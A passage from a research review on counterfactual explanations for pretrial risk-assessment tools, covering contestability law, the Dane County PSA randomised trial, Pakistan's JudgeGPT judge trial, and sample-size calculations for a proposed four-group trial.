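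For the 22-year-old, limits on the search could even hide the answer the judge wants. Suppose she allows only the number of missed court dates to change and accepts any different recommendation. The search then returns the result that the tool would recommend home detention if he had missed two or more dates, which does not help her decide whether to excuse the one he missed. She could more simply ask what the tool would recommend if he had missed none.

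### Describing the model instead of the defendant

Yacoby and colleagues wanted to tell judges how sensitive the model was, but their display did so through a series of altered defendants. A more direct display for the 22-year-old might read:

> The recommendation is monthly contact, based on a score of 3 points. Monthly contact covers scores of 2 and 3. One more point would change the recommendation to home detention, and two fewer would change it to release.

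This contains no invented record that the judge could mistake for a real one, but it could still mislead her. She might conclude that he almost warrants home detention and should have stricter conditions. P4 reacted similarly to the idea of a large jump.

The sensitivity of a recommendation also doesn't show whether it is accurate. A man with the maximum of 6 points on this table could lose any two of them and still get home detention, but that stability is not evidence that he would miss court. It would help to show the judge how often people with 2, 3 and 4 points missed court in the past. If those rates were nearly the same, the judge would have good reason to ignore the line between 3 and 4.

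None of the studies covered here tested such a display on judges. A court that uses the PSA could make a simple version by marking the defendant's box on the local matrix, so the judge can see the neighboring recommendations. Yacoby and colleagues left the matrix out because their edits concerned the tool's inputs, while the matrix starts from the tool's scores. Their judges therefore could not see how close a defendant was to a different recommendation. This might not have mattered, though, since the judges ignored the edits even after they understood them.

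### Adding feature attributions

Some lay users complained that counterfactuals did not explain the actual score, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggested adding attributions. On a points table, the points can serve as the attributions. If the 22-year-old's points appeared next to the statement about cut-offs, the judge could see that if she excused the missed date, the recommendation of monthly contact would be based entirely on his age.

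In the closest experiment, by Lee and Chew, adding counterfactuals to a SHAP chart led therapists to reject more wrong advice but also more correct advice. Liu and colleagues tested an editable display that also highlighted important features, but it did not improve predictions.

Both experiments added counterfactuals to an attribution. Neither compared counterfactuals alone with counterfactuals plus an attribution, the comparison needed to address the lay users' complaint.

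A combined display can also seem to contradict itself. For the 21-year-old with 12 points on the PSA, the attribution gives the pending charge the most weight, while the counterfactual shows that removing it would not change the result. Both are correct, but a judge who sees them together with no mention of the cut-offs could reasonably suspect an error.

### Helping the parties contest a decision

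Counterfactuals may be more useful to the parties than to the judge. A defendant can dispute what the file says about his past, or how much it should count. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving the person affected by a decision information that he can use as a basis for demanding that it be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, but it does not have to prove the decision wrong.

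They distinguish contesting a decision from getting advice on how to do better next time. A rejected job applicant who hears that one more internship would have got her an interview can look for one. Someone who contests a decision is often more interested in features that should not have counted, such as race or age, most of which he cannot change. A developer who keeps only counterfactuals that people can act on would therefore remove many of those needed to contest a decision.

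In the 22-year-old's case, his lawyer could use the answers in the table of questions to decide how to use a short hearing. The hospital records will affect the recommendation only if the prosecutor can establish the pending charge.

The main legal support in Europe is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), which concerned the Austrian customer's phone contract. The credit agency had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It had also disclosed a score that suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led the phone company to turn her down.

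The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of a fully automated decision, mainly so that they can give their view of it and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court added that a counterfactual explanation could suffice for profiling like this, but left that for the Austrian court to decide. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

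The judgment concerns decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas a judge can reject a recommendation. The Court was also interpreting a legal right, so its view that such an explanation could be sufficient is not evidence that these explanations help people contest decisions more successfully.

A party who loses also needs to hear the judge's own reasons. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, held focus groups with 12 UK judges about AI in their work. One judge said a trial matters partly because the loser can say, "I had a fair hearing. I understand why I lost." When discussing whether AI could set out the reasoning behind a decision, another judge said that AI "isn't really undertaking that process". Solovey and colleagues add that the rule of law entitles litigants to reasons that are acceptable as reasons.

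An accurate counterfactual can still fail that test. "The tool would have recommended release if he were 23" is true of the 22-year-old, but few judges would want to give it as their reason for supervising him. His lawyer could make better use of it to argue that the recommendation should get less weight.

### Errors that counterfactuals miss

Huang and Grote examine several kinds of faulty decision and find that counterfactuals help with only some of them. Counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. An applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same, has strong grounds to contest the rejection.

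Even then, he has to find the right counterfactual. A model might still reject a black woman if only her race or only her gender were different, but accept her as a white man. With five legally protected yes-or-no features, there are 31 combinations of changes to check. This use is more limited in court because the PSA and many similar tools do not take race as an input, so changing a defendant's race would never change his score, even if biased policing had added to his record.

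Counterfactuals can also reveal that a general pattern does not fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the rating depends on his diet, which is reasonable in general because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassaemia, and people with that condition tend to have too much iron. A defendant who missed court because he was in hospital could make a similar argument. Both need to know enough to connect the counterfactual with their own circumstances.

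Counterfactuals are poor at exposing mistakes in the data or the calculation. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank told her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she could work out that hers was already lower and notice the mistake. But the bank might instead give her an equally true counterfactual about something else. It would do better to check its record with her and run the application again.

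The same thing can happen with the points table. Suppose the missed court date on the 22-year-old's record belongs to another man with the same name. None of the four single edits that change his recommendation removes the missed court date, so the usual list would not draw attention to the mistake.

A software fault could be even harder to find. If the program counted the missed date twice, he would have 4 points and a recommendation of home detention. Counterfactuals from the same program would accurately describe that faulty calculation. His lawyer could catch the error by adding up the points by hand.

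In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice similarly treated checking the accuracy of personal data as a separate part of the right of access, so a counterfactual explanation would not replace a copy of the record.

### Several questions and expert help

Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful for contesting decisions by letting people put several questions of their own to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. This would make it harder for an organisation to pick only the counterfactuals that suit it. A case worker who knew the model and had seen earlier disputes would also have a better idea of what to ask. They also propose adding a model card, a short document about how the model performs, extended to list the features that matter most on average.

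The proposal has drawbacks. Someone who can ask unlimited questions may be able to reconstruct a secret model or infer private information from its outputs, so Huang and Grote accept that the number of questions must be limited. Case workers also cost money. Both problems are smaller with the PSA, because its points are already public and a defence lawyer can do much of the case worker's job. A commercial instrument with a secret formula would probably need a limit on questions.

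Huang and Grote argue from examples and did not test their proposal on users. The experiments by Liu and Kölmel give little reason to think that lay people would ask good questions on their own, so the case worker seems more important than the extra questions.

For simplicity, Huang and Grote also assume that the machine makes the decision. In court, the judge does, so a lawyer who shows after the decision that the recommendation was wrong still has to persuade someone that it influenced the judge. She avoids that problem if she can raise the error before the judge decides, so both sides should have access to the tool before the hearing.

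## Testing whether court decisions improve

To learn whether its judges make better decisions after adopting one of these designs, a court has to compare their decisions with what defendants would have done after release, which is unknown for many defendants. Usefulness ratings and counts of how often judges change their minds don't measure whether decisions have improved.

### Conduct that nobody sees

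When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether he returned to court and whether the police arrested him again, but it never learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and the police rearrest 14 of them. Those 14 mistakes are visible, but she may also have jailed up to 30 people who would have stayed out of trouble. A stricter colleague who releases 50 and sees seven rearrested has a lower rearrest rate, 14% against 20%, but he may have jailed 20 more harmless people.

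One way to fill the gap is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same features. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this fails if the judge jailed people because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse. Another way is to use differences between judges, as *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) does for bail decisions in New York City. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would hold, so their cases show how such people behave. Because some conduct still goes unseen, the method gives a range instead of a single figure.

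Testing whether decisions improve also requires deciding how much each kind of mistake matters. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) separates harm to the public, when a decision leads to a crime, from harm to the arrested person, when a milder decision would also have led to no crime. The first is hard to measure because showing that a release caused a crime requires knowing that the same person would not have committed it under supervision, and nobody can observe that person under both decisions. Researchers can instead estimate a measure of harm that counts the crime itself, whatever caused it, and adds a penalty for needless harshness.

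For a rent cut, there is no later event to check at all.

### The Dane County trial

Random assignment solves part of the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran the first randomised field trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and the court received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the number's last digit was even. Nobody but the clerk knew the next number, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

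In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. In each case, the court chose between a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release. They counted a decision as wrong if the court gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have committed one on a signature bond.

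The second kind of mistake can't be counted directly, because no one can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But the researchers needed only the difference between the two groups. Assignment was random, so the share of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond should be the same in both. For these people, a signature bond was the right decision and cash bail was the wrong one. If one group has a higher share of these right decisions, its share of the wrong ones must be lower by the same amount.

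The counts in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the first analysis of the trial, are enough to work this through:

| Decision and outcome | Without PSA (943 cases) | With PSA (948 cases) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

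With the PSA, the share of cases that ended in a signature bond followed by a crime fell by 1.1 percentage points. The share with a correct signature bond rose by 0.7 points, so the share with unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by 0.7 points. In total, wrong decisions fell by 1.7 points, which differs from the sum of the two figures because of rounding.

Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, since a simple 95% interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5.5. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data, adjusted for the defendants' characteristics, and also found no significant improvement. They call their estimates relatively precise, but by the simple calculation the interim data rule out only large effects, and a three-point fall in wrong decisions would have been easy to miss.

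The method also depends on the printout affecting a defendant's conduct only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant his score, for example, might frighten him into appearing in court. This risk would be greater with counterfactuals, because a defendant who hears that one more missed court date would mean home detention knows what to avoid.

### Who got bail and how many

The PSA had some effect on the decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that 69.9% of decisions matched the recommendation when the court had not seen it, and 75.5% when it had. Both groups had 705 signature bonds, so the tool changed who got cash bail but barely changed how many people did.

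Judges' decisions matched the PSA in three of every four cases where it was provided, but most of that agreement would have happened anyway. Measuring reliance by agreement in those cases alone would therefore overstate it.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had decided every case. They could calculate only a range of possible results, because the trial had no group decided that way. Following the PSA alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the humans imposed. Overall, the humans' decisions were clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed, was also harsher than the humans when given the same inputs.

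### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the results of the whole trial. Judicial officers called commissioners made the decisions, and the prosecution and defence could see the PSA whenever the commissioner could.

The clearest shift was among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5. Of these, 58% got a signature bond without the PSA and 45% with it, and most of the difference was made up by cash bail of $500 or less. Yet new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

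The first of two tentative explanations from Danser and colleagues is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in this county. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail, those with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. If so, a judge would learn little about risk even from an accurate counterfactual about the score.

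The other explanation is that bail hardly affects what people do. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Suppose the PSA changed one decision in ten, and one in twenty of those defendants responded to bail. New crime could then change in at most one case in 200, far too few for a trial of this size to detect. An explanation that improved judges' decisions could therefore leave the crime rate unchanged. Counting wrong decisions, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it measures whether the judge identified the right people, regardless of how bail then affected them.

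### Sentencing and the wider evidence

Results from sentencing are similar. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to risk scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who discuss the same study, add that the tool's influence declined over time. A three-month trial might therefore have measured that influence at its peak.

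The tools could do better than this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation in which a machine learning model that made the release decisions itself could have cut pretrial crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%. Those gains would come from replacing the judge, and the review finds at most modest effects when a judge keeps the decision.

The most favourable figures in the review come from a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, with odds ratios of 0.63 for incarceration and 0.85 for reoffending. These ratios would reduce an incarceration rate of 30% to 21%, which would be a large change if it were real, and a reoffending rate of 30% to about 27%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the meta-analysis rated the evidence as weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give more weight to the Dane County trial and call it reasonably powered. It seems to have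 had reasonable power to detect a transformative effect, but not a small one.

An average can also hide harm to one group. Albright found that Kentucky's lenient bail recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because officials differed in how closely they followed the recommendations.

### A generative assistant for judges in Pakistan

In the largest trial of AI with judges, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomised 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half of the country's total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. Unlike the PSA, JudgeGPT does not score defendants or recommend outcomes, and the researchers did not test counterfactual explanations. The trial is still relevant here for what it shows about training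 and about measuring quality.

One group of 1,197 judges got the assistant and a three-week course of six 90-minute lectures on using it in their work. Another 180 got the assistant and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took the general course but did not get the assistant, so the researchers could compare judges who had all had some training.

The specific course greatly increased use of the assistant. Judges who took it logged in about 56 times and sent 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who had the assistant and the general course. It also shifted use towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions whose answers are hard to verify. If a trial provided a counterfactual display without training, judges would probably never open it, so the trial would reveal little about how the display affects decisions. Even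 with training, judges may not find it useful. The second group of judges in Yacoby and colleagues' study had more instruction and still ignored the edits.

Mehmood and colleagues also report that a district where about 20% of judges had the assistant and the specific course resolved roughly 1,848 more cases a year, a rise of 6.3%. This result is less certain than the one about use. The court records cover whole districts, so the researchers had to compare districts with more and fewer trained judges, and they had only one year of data after the training.

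The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges produced the whole 6.3% rise, each of them would have had to resolve about 31% more cases, using a tool they opened roughly three times every two weeks. They may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, or the districts may have differed in some other way.

Mehmood and colleagues counted appeals to check that faster decisions had not lowered quality. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of trained judges was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a change of less than 1%. This is some evidence against a large rise in careless rulings. But parties appeal when they can afford to and think they might win, so a well-written judgment may discourage an appeal even when the judgment is wrong. Reversals by a higher court would be better evidence, but the researchers expect to wait several years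 for them.

Counterfactual explanations would make appeals even harder to interpret. One of their purposes is to help people contest decisions, so a rise in appeals could mean that the explanations were working.

Asking experts to compare opinions is also an imperfect test, because they often disagree. The researchers had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the training, and two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample. The lawyers agreed with the model about which opinion was better 70.6% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

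### A trial with four groups

None of these field studies gave judges counterfactual explanations, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mention no field trial that did. A trial that filled the gap would need four groups of judges:

- No advice: the case file only.
- Advice alone: the file and the recommendation.
- Counterfactuals: the file, the recommendation and a way to see what would change it.
- Attributions: the file, the recommendation and the points each feature contributed.

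The main comparison is between advice alone and advice with counterfactuals. The attribution group shows whether counterfactuals have any effect that a simpler explanation would not have. The group without advice shows whether the recommendation itself improves decisions. If the recommendation is no better than the judges' own decisions, as in Dane County, an explanation that leads judges to follow it more closely will not improve their decisions.

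All the judges should have training of the same length, as in Pakistan, but its content should match what each group will see. The counterfactual group should also answer a test question about whether the defendant's actual record has changed, because all eight American judges mistakenly thought it had.

In Dane County, the same commissioners decided cases with and without the PSA. This design is efficient, but it works only if seeing the tool in one case does not affect decisions in later ones. That condition is unlikely to hold for counterfactuals, because judges may apply what they learn about the model to later cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate other ways of assigning cases to judges, and measured how much each changed the estimated effect. Assigning each judge to one group for the whole trial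 is safer, but takes far more cases.

Utah would be a convenient place for such a test. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the PSA there, in which judges made the first release decision from a file, without a hearing. They used an online system to read the charges and a police officer's sworn account, search the criminal record if they wished, and enter their decision. The system could show an explanation to some judges and not others, and researchers could later read what the judges had read. The drawback is that no defence lawyer is present to argue from a counterfactual.

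### Starting with cases whose outcome is known

Before a field trial, researchers could test the same four groups on old cases in which the court had released the defendant. The defendant's conduct after release is on record, whatever the judge in the study decides. A decision is wrong if the judge would jail someone who caused no trouble or release someone who did.

These defendants are not typical, since a judge once thought each of them safe enough to release. Judges may also behave differently when nobody's liberty is at stake. But the researchers can see every mistake and make sure that the recommendation is wrong often enough to test overreliance.

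Researchers can also plant errors in the files, such as a missed court date that a clerk's note further down attributes to another man. The correct recommendation is the one based on the corrected record, and a judge who relies on the uncorrected record has made a mistake, whatever the defendant did later. Judging by the example of McGrath's missed court dates, a counterfactual seems to have the best chance of helping with errors of this kind.

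The same test works for rulings with no later outcome. In a rent dispute, the form might give the tenant's loss of income as 80% while the accounts show 60%. Nobody can say what the ideal rent cut would be, but a cut based on the wrong figure can be corrected. Asking whether explanations make judges' percentages more alike would be a weaker test, because judges who all follow a bad recommendation will also agree.

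### How many cases

Suppose that 30% of decisions are wrong with advice alone, and that counterfactuals would reduce this to 27%. The number of cases needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates, 0.30 and 0.27. The terms in square brackets measure how much individual results vary, and the difference in the denominator is the improvement the trial has to detect.

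The two $z$ values set how often the trial may mislead. The first is 1.96, which limits the chance of announcing a difference when there is none to 5%. The second is 0.84, which gives 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, the trial will detect it four times in five. Their sum squared is about 7.85, so

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.21 + 0.1971)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}550$$

A starting error rate of 30% is a reasonable assumption. In the Dane County cases without the PSA, 22% of decisions were visible mistakes, and the total error rate could have been anywhere from 22% to 48%.

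The formula treats every case as independent, which is wrong when each judge decides many of them. Some judges make more mistakes than others, so a judge's fiftieth case adds less information than the first case of someone new. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this. A value of 0.05 means that 5% of the variation in whether decisions are wrong comes from differences between judges. With $m$ cases per judge, the number of cases has to grow by the factor

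$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$$

At 50 cases per judge, that is about 12,200 cases in each group. The value of 0.05 is also an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate it first.

| Cases per judge | Judges per group | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 515 | 5,150 |
| 50 | 245 | 12,200 |
| 200 | 195 | 38,900 |

Giving each judge more cases cannot make up for having too few judges. Even with unlimited cases, each group would need about 178 judges. A trial with four groups of 245 would need 980 judges. That is far more than in a study of eight, but Mehmood and colleagues recruited over 980 through a national judicial academy. An American trial would probably need to recruit from several states.

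These figures assume that researchers can see every mistake. In a field trial, they would have to infer unnecessary jailing from the difference between groups, which makes the measure much noisier. In the Dane County data, its variance is about 0.65, compared with 0.21 for an error that researchers can see directly. The number of cases needed per group then rises from 3,550 to about 11,300, before allowing for differences between judges. A trial with four groups would need nearly ten times as many cases as the Dane County trial enrolled in 30 months.

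A three-point improvement is also optimistic, given how little explanations added to advice in the laboratory. The trial would need about 32,600 independent cases per group to detect a fall from 30% to 29% when every mistake is visible. A court that cannot run a trial of that size can still test whether counterfactuals help judges catch planted errors, since any effect should be larger there.

### Outcomes fixed in advance

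Before the first case, the researchers should publish their main outcome measure and the weight they give to each kind of mistake. Otherwise, they could choose the weight that favours the tool. They should also name the main comparison. If they treat three comparisons as equally important and correct for testing all three, the basic requirement rises from 3,550 cases per group to about 4,740.

Mehmood and colleagues registered a plan before their analysis but later departed from it, mainly because court records and usage logs had since become available. They list the changes, so readers can judge them.

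For the trial of counterfactuals, the plan might look like this:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Wrong decisions (main outcome) | Share of cases, with the weights set beforehand |
| Planted errors | Share in which the judge corrects the record or departs from the faulty recommendation |
| Reliance | Agreement with right and wrong recommendations, counted separately |
| Understanding | Questions about what the model would recommend for an altered case |
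| Fairness | Differences in wrong decisions between racial groups |
| Ratings | Usefulness of the explanation, and confidence in the judge's own decision |

Researchers need to calculate the recommendation in every group, including the one where judges don't see it. Otherwise, they would mistake agreement that would have occurred anyway for reliance on the recommendation, as the Dane County figures show.

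The usefulness ratings come last, but they are worth collecting. With 245 judges in the counterfactual group, a correlation between ratings and error rates would be statistically significant if its size were about 0.13 or more. This would be a more sensitive test than the experiment with lay people could offer of whether the judges who rate an explanation as useful are the ones it helps.
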